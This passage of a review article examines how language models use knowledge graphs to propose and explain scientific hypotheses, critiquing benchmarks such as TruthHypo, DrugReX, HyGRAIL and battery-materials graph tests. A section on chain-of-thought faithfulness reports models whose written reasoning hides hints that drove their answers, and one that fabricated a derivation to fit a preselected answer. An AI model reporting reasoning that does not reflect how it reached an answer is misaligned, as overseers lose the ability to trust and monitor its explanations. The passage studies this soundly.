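The confidence score is also hard to interpret. With KG-CoI, GPT-4o answered 86% of the questions correctly, but its confidence score was only 44%. For Llama-3.1-70B, KG-CoI raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.3% while confidence fell from 35.2% to 30.8%. Errors by GPT-4o-mini, the model that checks the claims, may be part of the reason. On a sample of 100 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 74% and 72% of the time, whereas the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time.

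### TruthHypo and findings from later years

A year later, the same group built a stricter test, TruthHypo, described in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They split the PubTator graph by date, so that systems may use relations from articles published before 2023 and are tested on relations from articles published in 2024 or later. The researchers removed pairs already linked in the older part of the graph and kept only new relations reported in more than one article. They added pairs with no recorded relation, which make up a third of the 2,024 questions. The questions cover 1,209 chemical-gene pairs, 547 gene-gene pairs and 268 disease-gene pairs. The literature search also covers only articles published before 2023, and the four language models were trained on material available before 2024.

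This makes it much harder for a model to answer from memory, but articles from 2023 belong to neither part of the graph. A relation that first appeared in 2023 and that several articles repeated in 2024 could therefore count as new, even if a model had read about it in training.

Each model chose among three answers: two kinds of relation, such as a positive or a negative correlation, and no relation. These are the percentages of questions they got right:

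| Model | Alone | With graph | With articles | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.23 | 43.73 | 44.76 | 39.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.03 | 60.18 | 54.84 | 57.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.79 | 58.65 | 56.67 | 59.93 |
| GPT-4o | 61.81 | 62.15 | 60.82 | 66.95 |

Answering "no relation" every time would score 33%. The graph alone raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by eight points and barely changed the other three models' scores. GPT-4o, which gained 11 points from the graph in the KG-CoI test, gained a third of a point here. It improved by five points when it had both the graph and the articles. The smallest model did worse with both than with neither. The comparison between columns matters more than the scores themselves because all four models are now old.

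The graph helped GPT-4o detect relations much more than it helped the model identify their kind, according to counts worked out from the precision and recall that Xiong and colleagues published. Of the 1,350 true relations in the test, the model detected about 940 alone and about 1,146 with the graph, while false alarms rose only from about 133 to 168. But the number of relations for which it also chose the right kind rose only from about 710 to 752. The paths for carbon tetrachloride and zolpidem have the same weakness, since their links don't settle the direction of the effect.

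### How far grounding predicts truth

TruthHypo includes KnowHD, a detector for unsupported claims that scores each hypothesis for groundedness. A language model splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims. For each claim, a program retrieves material from before 2023: up to eight article abstracts or passages, the triples that join two things named in the claim, or both. A language model then decides whether this material fully supports the claim. Groundedness is the share of claims that are supported, so three supported claims out of four give a score of 75%.

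This measure resembles KG-CoI's confidence score, but it also checks claims against articles. When GPT-4o-mini answered the chemical–gene questions from its own knowledge, the graph supported 44.8% of its claims, the articles supported 67.3%, and the two together supported 74.5%. The articles therefore supported many claims that the graph did not. KG-CoI's low confidence scores may partly reflect gaps in its graph, as well as claims the models made up.

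Among hypotheses a model produced in the same way, groundedness helps predict which are true. On the chemical–gene questions, GPT-4o-mini, given both the graph and articles, was right 60.96% of the time overall and 72.77% when groundedness was above 80%. That difference is useful to a laboratory choosing what to test, though more than a quarter of the well-grounded answers were wrong.

Groundedness is a poor way to compare different set-ups, however. With articles in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's groundedness on the same questions rose from 74.5% to 83.2% because the articles gave it more claims that a checker could confirm, but its accuracy fell from 61.3% to 59.8%. Xiong and colleagues report that common errors among well-grounded hypotheses include wrongly concluding that two things are unrelated and merely repeating or rephrasing the supplied text. Groundedness also puts new hypotheses at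 a disadvantage, because no earlier article should support their conclusions.

The group also used groundedness to choose among answers. GPT-4o-mini produced five hypotheses per question, and the program kept the one with the highest groundedness score. When the prompt included information from the graph and articles, this raised accuracy from 59.9% to 63.4%. With no outside knowledge in the prompt, the same method reached 59.8%, below the 61.9% from taking the most common of the five answers.

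A final study used open-ended hypotheses, which have no answer key. Two experts compared 54 pairs of hypotheses and picked the one they thought more likely to be true. The hypotheses in each pair addressed the same question but differed widely in groundedness. The experts preferred the better-grounded one 59.3% of the time, or in 32 of the 54 pairs. Xiong and colleagues report this as significant (p = 0.027), but coin tosses would give at least 32 out of 54 about one time in nine. The reported p-value fits a calculation that treats the two shares, 59.3% and 40.7%, as independent measurements, although one determines the other. The experts also judged only how plausible the hypotheses were, and nobody tested them.

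### Repairing an explanation until it passes

KnowHD scores a finished rationale. *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a similar check to rewrite faulty rationales. The system starts from two concepts that someone already suspects are related and explains how the connection might work.

Its graph joins two biomedical concepts whenever the same abstract mentions both, so a link doesn't show what one does to the other. A program finds the shortest paths between the two concepts, and a neural network ranks them. The network learned from past discoveries. A path counted as a good example if all its intermediate concepts appeared in the later abstracts that reported the discovery, and as a bad one otherwise. The training therefore rewards paths for containing the right concepts, including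 those that a later abstract mentions only as background. On discoveries from 2022 onwards, the ranking had an average precision of 0.536, compared with 0.153 for an ordinary biomedical search model.

The language model receives the abstracts behind a path and writes an explanation. The program SemRep then extracts triples from the explanation, and another program, AGATHA, checks them. A triple passes if it is already in AGATHA's records. If it isn't, AGATHA predicts how plausible it is, and the triple passes if it ranks in the top 10% among random pairs of related concepts. When a triple fails, the system replaces the abstract that probably led to it with another about the same link, and the language model rewrites the explanation, for up to five rounds. More of the checking is symbolic than in KG-CoI because programs extract the triples and look them up, but the plausibility score comes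 from a neural network.

Tyagin and colleagues tested this on 106 pairs. The error rate is the share of extracted triples that fail AGATHA's check:

| Model | No graph | Abstracts from the path | Abstracts and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.021 |

Supplying the abstracts didn't lower the error rate for any of the three models. Repair did, but the repair loop rewrites each explanation until AGATHA flags no errors, and AGATHA also measures the error rate. The improvement therefore shows that the loop works as designed, but doesn't establish that the explanations became more accurate. An independent check of the explanations, by experts or another program, would be more informative.

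The largest model, used without a graph, had the lowest error rate of all. Tyagin and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the model's training data included articles from 2022 onwards, some of which report the discoveries in the test. That is a good reason to doubt that its score measures foresight. But the same model also generated the explanations in the other two columns, and the abstracts raised its error rate almost fourfold. One possible reason, found in a study they cite, is that language models tend to let supplied text override what they learned in training.

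The graph did better on another measure, the overlap between the concepts in an explanation and those in the later abstract that reported the discovery. For Llama-3.3 70B, the overlap rose from 7.1% to 8.1% with the abstracts and was 7.8% after repair. Experts in drug discovery also reviewed explanations for five pairs they had proposed themselves, and found the explanations plausible. The best of the five connects the antifungal drug isavuconazole to the cancer drug sunitinib through the enzyme CYP3A4, which isavuconazole inhibits. This can raise sunitinib to toxic levels. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the graph helped.

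### DrugReX and the value of whole sentences

*DrugReX* (Huang, Paek and colleagues, 2025) ranks drugs for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias using TransE embeddings of a graph of 25 million relations from the biomedical literature. Each drug's score is the average of the predicted link between the drug and the disease, the drug's similarity to drugs that already treat the disease, and the disease's similarity to diseases that the drug already treats. GPT-4 then explained ten of the top candidates, but its explanations are after-the-fact rationales that had no influence on the ranking.

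For each drug, GPT-4 wrote several explanations from different material, and experts rated their quality from 1 to 5:

| Material in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sentences from the articles behind the graph's links | 3.7 |
| The same kind of sentences, mixed with unrelated ones | 3.4 |
| Triples only, mixed with unrelated ones | 1.9 |
| Only the names of the drug and the disease | 2.2 |

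Consensus, a commercial search tool for research papers that also runs on GPT-4, scored 3.0. GPT-4 did no better with triples than with nothing added, since the difference between 1.9 and 2.2 is well within chance. The graph was useful for finding relevant sentences, which held the detail the experts wanted. With only triples, GPT-4 cited its material correctly 96.9% of the time, slightly more often than with sentences, so accurate citations do not guarantee that an explanation is informative to an expert.

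GPT-4 without the graph was a weak comparison because it had no sources. Consensus was a fairer one, and the graph's sentences still did better. However, all ten drugs had already been in clinical trials for dementia. The researchers removed the direct links marking a drug as a treatment for the disease, but some of the remaining sentences came from articles about those trials. For example, the explanation for phenserine reports that the drug lowered amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, in patients' spinal fluid. Phenserine's developers had designed it for Alzheimer's. GPT-4 was summarising a case that researchers had already made, which is easier than making one for an untried drug.

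### HyGRAIL and the doubtful cases

*HyGRAIL* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to screen pairs before a language model considers them, because asking the model about every possible pair in a large graph would cost too much. The graph is MatKG, which software built from the materials-science literature. It links materials, properties, applications and laboratory methods, and records how many papers support each link.

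The graph network scores every candidate link. HyGRAIL uses a separate set of known cases to choose a lower and an upper threshold for these scores. It rejects candidates below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, because the network was reliable in those ranges. It sends only the candidates in between to the language model, reducing calls to it by 54% on average.

For each doubtful candidate, a program collects evidence from the graph. It ranks the links e of each node by

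score(e) = α · n(e) + (1 − α) · w(e)

Here n(e) reflects how many papers support the link, on a logarithmic scale where the best-supported link gets 1. The term w(e) is the link's share of all the papers supporting the node's links of the same type. Suppose 90 papers link a material to hardness and ten link it to transparency. With α = 0.5, hardness scores 0.95 and transparency 0.32, so hardness comes first. The program also collects paths of two or three links between the material and, say, the application. It turns everything into sentences, using either fixed templates or a language model, and a reviewing model gives a verdict and a confidence score.

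The formula for ranking evidence and the fixed templates are easy to audit, but the templates can produce claims that the graph does not support. For a path with a high score, the template produces the sentence "A strong mechanistic link exists", followed by the names on the path. The links in MatKG are undirected associations, so the word "mechanistic" comes from the template. The reviewing model then evaluates a claim about mechanism that nobody has established.

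The test used a sample of 3,000 nodes, with 20 unlinked pairs for every true link and the most recent links held back. Sun and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accepting every candidate would score 0.091. The best version of HyGRAIL scored 0.429 with the evidence and 0.116 without it. The graph network alone scored 0.107. A method that combines graph features with the meanings of the names, adapted from *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025), scored 0.187.

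These figures need some caution. HyGRAIL's best score comes from one of three graph networks, and the other two reached only 0.219 and 0.117. Every recall figure for the best network is a multiple of 1/77. The whole test has 403 true links of seven types, and 77 is the number of links of one type, which joins a material to a method for characterising it. The best score may therefore cover only that type. If so, HyGRAIL accepted 49 candidates and 27 were right. That is a good hit rate when only one candidate in 21 is true, but learning that a certain technique can be used to examine a certain material is a modest discovery. The rival methods' recall figures don't fit the same pattern, so the comparison may not be like for like. Sun and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.460 in a separate experiment for a combination that scores 0.117 in the main results, and don't explain the difference.

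The language model without evidence was not a very strong baseline either. All four reviewing models were small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and a larger model might already contain much more knowledge of materials science. The evidence template also includes the graph network's score, which the version without evidence did not receive, so some of the gain could come from that score rather than from the facts about materials.

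### Teams of agents

The systems described so far choose among a few answers or explain a given pair, whereas SciAgents, by Alireza Ghafarollahi and Markus Buehler, produces open-ended research proposals in materials science. It samples a path between two concepts in a graph and passes it to several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. An "ontologist" agent explains the concepts and relations on the path, "scientist" agents develop a proposal from them, and a "critic" agent reviews it. Only the sampling is symbolic, since the agents work by exchanging text.

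The survey *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) credits SciAgents with "automatic discovery of interdisciplinary knowledge". That claim is too strong for a proposal that nobody has tested. A critic agent may notice a contradiction or a missing control, but it adds no evidence about whether the material would work. Because the proposals are open-ended, they can't be scored against a hidden link. A fair comparison would use the same team of agents with no path, or with a path of randomly chosen concepts, since an unusual combination of ideas may be enough to make a proposal look original.

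*FIG-MAC* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made part of that comparison for a similar system that proposes AI research. The system's graph splits 26,917 conference papers into research questions and solutions, and adds "inspired" links where a solution in one paper seems to have helped prompt a question in another. Three experts labelled examples of these links, and a language model labelled the rest. A graph neural network suggests more links. FIG-MAC starts from a question, follows chains of links, retrieves similar papers, and has agents draft, review and revise a hypothesis.

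The main score is for novelty:

novelty = (distance from older papers × citation rank of similar recent papers) / distance from recent papers

FIG-MAC scored 0.684, compared with 0.519 for the best of three rival systems and 0.289 for the same agents without outside knowledge. Most of its lead over the rivals comes from a smaller denominator, because its hypotheses were closer to recent papers (those from 2022 onwards). But its graph contains papers up to 2024, so it can raise its "novelty" score by staying close to papers already in the graph. A language model without the graph can't do this, so comparing the two on this measure is unfair.

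The model Qwen-Max both wrote and rated the hypotheses. It gave FIG-MAC's hypotheses 8.7 out of 10 for novelty and the best rival's 8.5. Five doctoral students also gave ratings, which averaged 7.3, compared with 7.8 for the model's. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the hypotheses were true.

### Structure that the model writes itself

Buehler's Graph-PRefLexOR (2025) trains a language model to write out a graph of concepts and relations as part of its reasoning towards an answer. A reader can inspect this graph more easily than a page of prose and see which relation a conclusion is supposed to depend on. But the model generates the links in the same way as the rest of its text, so they have no provenance. Checking the answer against the graph would only compare one part of the model's output with another. To find out whether the links are true, someone would have to check them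 against an independent source, as KnowHD does with the claims in a rationale.

DN-Hypo-Pipeline, which builds hypotheses in the form of Hempel's deductive explanations, has the same limitation. The hypotheses are structured as logical arguments, but language models do all the reasoning. For a paper on word embeddings, the laws they suggested included Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Logic appears only as one of the criteria a language model uses to score each law. No program checks that the conclusion follows from the premises, although a symbolic system could enforce this requirement better than any other part of Hempel's account.

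Lin and colleagues compared 60 ideas from this pipeline with 12 from direct prompting, all based on three well-known AI papers. For each paper, each of four language models produced five ideas with the pipeline and one with the direct prompt. Comparing the best of five with a single attempt favours the pipeline even if its ideas are no better on average. The pipeline also scored higher on average, which is a fairer comparison, with both the human experts and the language models that served as judges. When Lin and colleagues used the median of the five instead, the difference was still significant in the experts' scores but not in the language models' scores (p = 0.086). The four models that judged the ideas had also written them.

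The direct prompt was a weak baseline because it had no retrieved papers, no intermediate steps and no ranking of options. The pipeline's advantage might come mostly from the extra material and computing time rather than from Hempel's account of explanation. A better control would use the same papers and the same number of model calls for ordinary brainstorming and revision. For systems that use a graph, the equivalent control keeps the prompt the same length but changes the facts in it, as some experiments now do.

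## Whether the graph determines what the language model proposes

The MARS audit showed that a walking agent's path can mislead even though the agent followed it. Language models raise a more basic doubt about faithfulness, because a model may cite a path that did not affect its choice.

### How a cited path can be idle

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A program can supply the path from Paris to France to the euro, and the model will answer "euro". But the model probably learned that answer in training, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the path. The same doubt arises when a model proposes fish oil for Raynaud's disease, since it has probably read about Swanson's hypothesis.

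In the system that *DrugReason* (2026) describes, someone pairs a drug with a disease before the system retrieves any paths between them from the graph. The paths can therefore affect the system's verdict on the pair, but not which pair it considers.

Several common measures can't detect when a graph path had no effect on the answer. *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), which tests models on drug repurposing, uses "faithfulness" to mean how truthfully a summary reflects the retrieved part of the graph. In *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged that at least 90% of correct answers came from the retrieved triples. The euro answer would pass both checks. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites a study by Ahmad and Khan in which answers scored as well on word overlap without the graph as with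 it, although they lost their traceable evidence.

### Changing one link

A better test is to change the graph and see whether the output changes to match. Suppose the prompt contains Swanson's two triples and an unrelated one:

- (fish oil, lowers, blood viscosity)
- (blood viscosity, runs high in, Raynaud's disease)
- (aspirin, relieves, headache)

The system has to say whether these facts support trying fish oil for Raynaud's disease, and why. If its explanations are faithful, it should respond to changes like this:

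| Change to the graph | Output of a faithful system |
|---|---|
| None | Proposes fish oil and cites both links |
| Delete "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" | Reports that the graph no longer supports the proposal |
| Reverse it to "fish oil raises blood viscosity" | Warns that fish oil might make the disease worse |
| Delete "aspirin relieves headache" | Gives the same proposal for the same reasons |

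If the system still recommends fish oil and mentions viscosity after the deletion, the deleted link did not lead it to the recommendation. The system may have learned good reasons for the recommendation in training, but then the path is the wrong explanation. The last row is a control, since some models change their answers whenever the prompt changes. If the graph held another path from fish oil to the disease, deleting one link might change the reasons but not the proposal.

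Pham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on 4,028 general-knowledge questions. Each had four possible answers, including the true one, a false substitute and "insufficient information". A model that always received the graph chose the right answer 60.9% of the time when the path was intact. When the researchers cut the path, it chose "insufficient information" 54.6% of the time. When they put a false substitute in the graph, such as the French franc for the euro, it followed the altered graph only 42.4% of the time. Memory can't explain all of these failures, because the model also made many mistakes when the path was intact.

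Telling the model how relevant each fact was to the question raised accuracy on intact graphs from 62.8% to 69.0%, but lowered it on cut graphs from 55.4% to 47.4%. The remaining facts still looked relevant, so the model was more likely to answer from them. Systems that rank evidence before passing it to a language model could have the same problem.

The rest of the prompt also affects how closely the model follows the graph. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a language model judges a hypothesis using a graph of causes and effects. When the researchers swapped in a different valid graph and showed the model nothing else, its answer changed to match in 90.1% of 192 cases. When they also showed it the original text, which contradicted the new graph, the figure fell to 28.1%. Most hypothesis generators are closer to the second set-up, because they supply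 abstracts or a description of the problem along with the graph.

Graphs may matter more when the model's training text contains little about the subject. *K-Paths* (2025) reports that adding paths from a biomedical graph significantly improved language models' predictions of interactions between emerging drugs, without further training. Training text presumably contains less about those drugs than about established ones.

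### Altering the graph in battery research

The most detailed test on scientific hypotheses appeared in May 2026. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, took 100 problems in battery materials and built a graph of 15 to 18 triples for each. The triples cover the material, the way it fails, a proposed remedy, the mechanism by which the remedy works, and the claimed outcome. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B) wrote a hypothesis for every problem under 11 graph conditions, which makes 3,300 hypotheses. Further experiments added other conditions. The main alterations were:

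- removing the graph
- replacing it with one from a different problem, which the researchers call a random graph
- shuffling the relation labels, so that a remedy might appear as a failure
- keeping only one, two, four or eight triples.

The graphs contain much of the answer. For example, one problem concerns metal–iodine batteries, which lose capacity because iodine compounds dissolve and migrate. Its graph includes both the remedy, a porous carbon host doped with nitrogen and phosphorus, and the mechanism, which is that the host traps those compounds. A model can therefore write a good "hypothesis" by restating the graph. Sourav and colleagues ran a control that removed the outcome triples but kept the remedy and the mechanism. Their experiments show whether models use the facts they are given, which is easier than reasoning from those facts to something new.

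They used two main measures. Triple recall is the share of the objects in the graph's triples that the hypothesis mentions:

recall(y, G) = (objects of G that appear in y) / (all objects of G)

Relation fidelity is the share of the graph's relation types, such as failure or mechanism, for which the hypothesis contains at least one word from a fixed list. "Because" and "via" count as signs of a mechanism, "coating" of a remedy and "improve" of an outcome. The sentence "a coating will improve the battery via better chemistry" would therefore get credit for all three, although it describes no mechanism. Relation fidelity also can't show that a model gave each entity its correct role.

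### Two ways to score the hypotheses

These measures depend heavily on which graph is used as G. Suppose the full graph has 16 objects and a hypothesis mentions four of them. If the model received the full graph, recall is 4/16, or 0.25. If it received only the four triples containing those objects, recall for the same hypothesis is 1. If it received no graph, recall is 0 by convention, because there is nothing to compare with. Scoring every hypothesis against the full graph gives 0.25 in all three cases, which is fairer because the text is identical.

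Scoring against the supplied graph produced these differences:

| Comparison | Gemini | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: right graph minus another problem's | +0.290 | +0.038 | +0.008 |
| Relation fidelity: correct labels minus shuffled | +0.187 | +0.010 | −0.080 |
| Word coverage: right graph minus no graph | +0.757 | +0.062 | +0.005 |

Word coverage is the share of the words in the graph's objects that appear in the hypothesis. Gemini used more of a relevant graph than of an irrelevant one, and its language reflected the correct labels better than shuffled ones. Llama showed little sensitivity to either change. Mistral did better with shuffled labels, although Sourav and colleagues write that shuffling harmed it.

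The last row is weak evidence about the value of a graph, because hypotheses written without one automatically score 0. It also fits poorly with another of the study's experiments, in which Mistral's coverage with the full graph was 0.640. The differences between models in this table may therefore be partly due to how the main experiment was run.

In a smaller check with several hypotheses per problem, Llama mentioned 86% of the graph's objects when given the right graph and 88% when given another problem's graph. Mistral mentioned 82% and 83%. The graph clearly influenced what both models wrote, but they seemed to use it whether or not it suited the problem.

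Scoring against the full graph gives a different picture of how much the models needed. Sourav and colleagues report that hypotheses written with no graph still recovered substantial graph content. A separate experiment on 30 problems gives some idea of the scale. It compared triples chosen by a relevance formula with triples drawn at random from the same problem's graph, and these are the results for Llama:

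| Triples supplied | Recall, chosen | Recall, random | Distance, chosen | Distance, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.441 | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.506 | 0.380 | 0.356 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.608 | 0.341 | 0.305 |
| 8 | 0.771 | 0.801 | 0.178 | 0.177 |

Distance measures how far the hypothesis is in meaning from the one the model wrote with the full graph. Recall is the share of the graph's objects that the hypothesis mentions. With a single triple, Llama's recall was about 0.4. One triple contains only one object, so most of the others must have come from the problem statement or from Llama's training. With eight triples, recall was close to 0.8. The full graph gave about 0.65 in one of the study's experiments and 0.86 in another, so eight triples, half the graph, did roughly as well as all of them.

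Sourav and colleagues conclude that a small part of a graph often contains most of its useful content. Their results support this for half of the graph but less clearly for a quarter, because with four triples the hypothesis was only slightly closer to the full-graph version than with one.

Random triples gave higher recall than those chosen by the formula at every size, and Mistral showed the same pattern with four and eight triples. This may be because the formula favours triples whose objects share words with the problem statement, so it tends to select information the statement already contains. The success of random subsets is also a problem for explanation, because if many different sets of facts lead to much the same hypothesis, no particular set can be given as the reason for it.

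When the researchers added false triples in another experiment, those central to the problem changed the hypotheses more than marginal ones did. This is direct evidence that the models used the content of the triples to some extent. But removing the triples that hold the graph together changed the text less than removing peripheral ones. If the models had followed the graph as a chain, removing the connecting triples should have changed the text most.

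Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, offer a possible reason. They gave a language model descriptions of connected papers, web pages or products and asked it to classify one of them. Accuracy averaged 69.5% when the input preserved the graph's structure and 74.5% when it was a random sample of neighbours. They suggest that language models process graphs largely as unordered sets of descriptions. Their model was small and the task was classification rather than proposal, but this would explain why shuffled labels made so little difference to Llama. *MissDiag* (2026) adds that, across several kinds of question-answering system, losing links next to the answer harmed performance most consistently, while losing context around the starting point sometimes improved it.

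One materials scientist rated five of the battery examples without knowing which hypotheses came from which condition. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating for specific mechanisms was 2.4 without the graph, 3.8 with eight triples and 4.0 with the full graph. Scientific plausibility hardly changed, from 3.8 without the graph to 4.0 with all of it. For one electrolyte, the model proposed "tailored amphiphilic additives" without the graph and a fluorinated ether with it. The researchers had picked examples with a recall of 1 for the full graph and 0 for no graph, so the ratings probably exaggerate the typical difference.

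### Whether written reasoning reflects the model's reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This looks like a trace, and some researchers treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the written steps reflecting how the model reached its answer. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

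Researchers often test that assumption by adding a suggested answer to the prompt, finding cases in which it changes the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In one such test of two models from early 2025, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Barez and colleagues describe another experiment in which a model fitted its reasons to a conclusion. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it had started from 4 and chosen 0.8 because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. A model that has already selected a drug could likewise choose a protein to fit it, and a reader would see a sensible sequence from drug to protein to disease.

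Written reasoning may still contribute to a model's answer in some cases. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, and others that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need no written steps to propose a familiar drug, but it probably needs them for a long calculation. Explanations of easy hypotheses are therefore the least reliable guide to how the model reached them.

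The test for graphs also works for written reasoning. Researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same despite an error in a supposedly essential step, it did not depend on that step. These faithfulness tests are not yet routine. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of them, and those that report some use different methods. The report also notes that outside researchers have tested 18 leading models.

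### Forcing the output to follow real paths

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents a language model from writing a path that the graph doesn't contain. A program lists all paths of up to two links from the things named in the question and stores them as a tree of permitted word pieces. As the model writes, the program blocks any word piece that would leave the tree. If the only recorded fact about fish oil is that it lowers blood viscosity, then after "fish oil lowers" the model can write only "blood viscosity".

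The constraint guarantees that each link in a path is on record and that the links join up. Luo and colleagues call such a path "faithful", but a path can be faithful in this sense without showing what determined the answer. The constraint applies only to the path, and the model then writes a candidate answer freely. A second unconstrained language model reads ten paths with their candidate answers and gives the final answer. On Complex WebQuestions, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, removing the second model lowered the F1 score from 60.9 to 39.4, so the system's performance depends heavily on an unconstrained part.

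Luo and colleagues also switched the constraint off. Accuracy on the same questions barely changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model wrote a path to Tampa and then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. With the constraint on, the path ended at Mobile. The constraint improved the path, but the model evidently didn't need it to give the answer. On an easier set of questions, accuracy did fall without the constraint, so the real paths seem to have helped there.

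*Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a variant that requires each triple to exist in the graph but lets the model write freely between triples. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that confirming a path is in the graph doesn't show that it fits the question. Checking against a graph also can't show that the recorded links are true or test the new link that a hypothesis proposes.

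Letting a program produce the answer gives a stronger guarantee that it comes from the graph. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), the language model chooses which relations to follow and a program runs the query on the graph. For a question about American directors who have worked with Best Actor Oscar winners, the program also looks up each director's nationality, whereas a model relying on memory might include Tom Hooper, who is British. The paper's grounding score is 1 for an answer that comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 for one that relies partly on the model's memory and 0 for one that relies on memory alone. On Complex WebQuestions, the new system averaged 0.69, compared with 0.30 and 0.37 for two earlier systems that explore a graph. Its average is below 1 because it uses the model's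 memory when a query fails.

A drug-repurposing system could work this way if the language model chose a pattern, such as a substance that lowers a measure that is raised in the disease, and a program listed every drug that fits the pattern. Deleting the link between fish oil and blood viscosity would remove fish oil from the list, unless another path fitted the pattern. The language model's reasons for choosing the pattern would still need testing.

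## From documented links to real mechanisms

A program that lists every drug fitting a pattern gets its answer from the graph, so the answer can be no better than the links recorded there. Some of those links are false, and even a chain of only true links may not describe anything that happens in a patient.

### How often machine-read facts are wrong

Curators enter some of a graph's facts by hand, and software extracts many of the others from articles. SemRep, which Tyagin and colleagues used to turn explanations into triples, is one of the most widely used extractors. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020) compared its output with human annotations. Under strict scoring, 55% of SemRep's triples were correct, and it found only 34% of the annotated triples. Under more lenient scoring, those figures rose to 69% and 42%.

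Newer extractors do better. PubTator 3.0, the graph behind KG-CoI and TruthHypo, relies on a neural network called BioREx. Lai, Wei and colleagues (2023) report that BioREx has an F1 score of 79.6% on annotated abstracts. If its precision and recall are about equal, roughly one extracted relation in five is wrong. These scores measure only whether the software read the sentence correctly, and a correctly read sentence may still report a small study that nobody could repeat.

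Such errors add up along a chain. If five links are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, all five are true only 59% of the time. At 69%, SemRep's more lenient figure, all five are true 16% of the time. But the errors may not be independent. If all five links depended on reading the same abbreviation correctly, they would be true or false together, and the whole chain would be true 90% of the time. If no two errors ever fell in the same chain, it would be true only 50% of the time.

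Surprising hypotheses are probably worse than these averages, because false links often join unrelated things. Suppose a graph has 9,000 true links and 1,000 false ones, and that 2% of the true links and 40% of the false ones connect otherwise separate fields. Then 180 true links and 400 false ones connect separate fields, so 69% of these links are wrong even though 90% of the links in the whole graph are correct. A system that looks for unexpected connections would find mostly false ones.

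Requiring a link to appear in several articles removes many isolated misreadings, but it also removes new findings. The requirement doesn't help much when later articles only repeat the first. Automated checks have a similar limit. KnowHD, for instance, can count a claim as supported because of a mistake in the graph.

### What a triple leaves out

The Albany trial would add the triple (fish oil, treats, Raynaud's disease) to a graph. The later meta-analysis, which found no significant effect for nutritional supplements, would probably add nothing, because most graphs cannot record that a treatment failed. Hazra and Anandaram warn that drug-disease datasets often contain far more positive associations than negative or unsuccessful ones. When failures go unrecorded, a drug that failed in three trials looks the same as one that nobody has tried.

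Most triples also omit the conditions under which a finding holds, and the omission can make true findings look contradictory:

- Dose: aspirin raises uric acid in the blood at low doses and lowers it at high ones.
- Tissue: tamoxifen blocks the oestrogen receptor in the breast, which is why it helps against breast cancer, but activates it in the womb, where it raises the risk of cancer.
- Species: thalidomide deforms the limbs of human and rabbit embryos, but rats and mice are largely resistant.

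A graph may hold both (tamoxifen, blocks, oestrogen receptor) and (tamoxifen, activates, oestrogen receptor). Deleting the less common claim would remove a medically important fact, but keeping both lets a program build a chain of links to either conclusion. It is better to attach the tissue, dose and species to each link, but abstracts often don't state them, and splitting the evidence this way leaves fewer findings for each combination.

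Heavily studied subjects also distort a graph. Suppose researchers test one gene against 500 diseases and another against ten, using a statistical threshold that lets through 5% of false associations. Even if neither gene is related to any of the diseases, the first will collect about 25 links and the second will probably have one or none. The well-studied gene therefore adds more routes between drugs and diseases, including more false ones. Simply removing well-connected genes would not correct this, since some have many links because they matter in many diseases.

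### True links that lead to a false conclusion

In the early 2000s, a graph could have contained two well-supported facts about HDL, the so-called good cholesterol:

- (torcetrapib, raises, HDL cholesterol)
- (HDL cholesterol, runs low in, heart disease)

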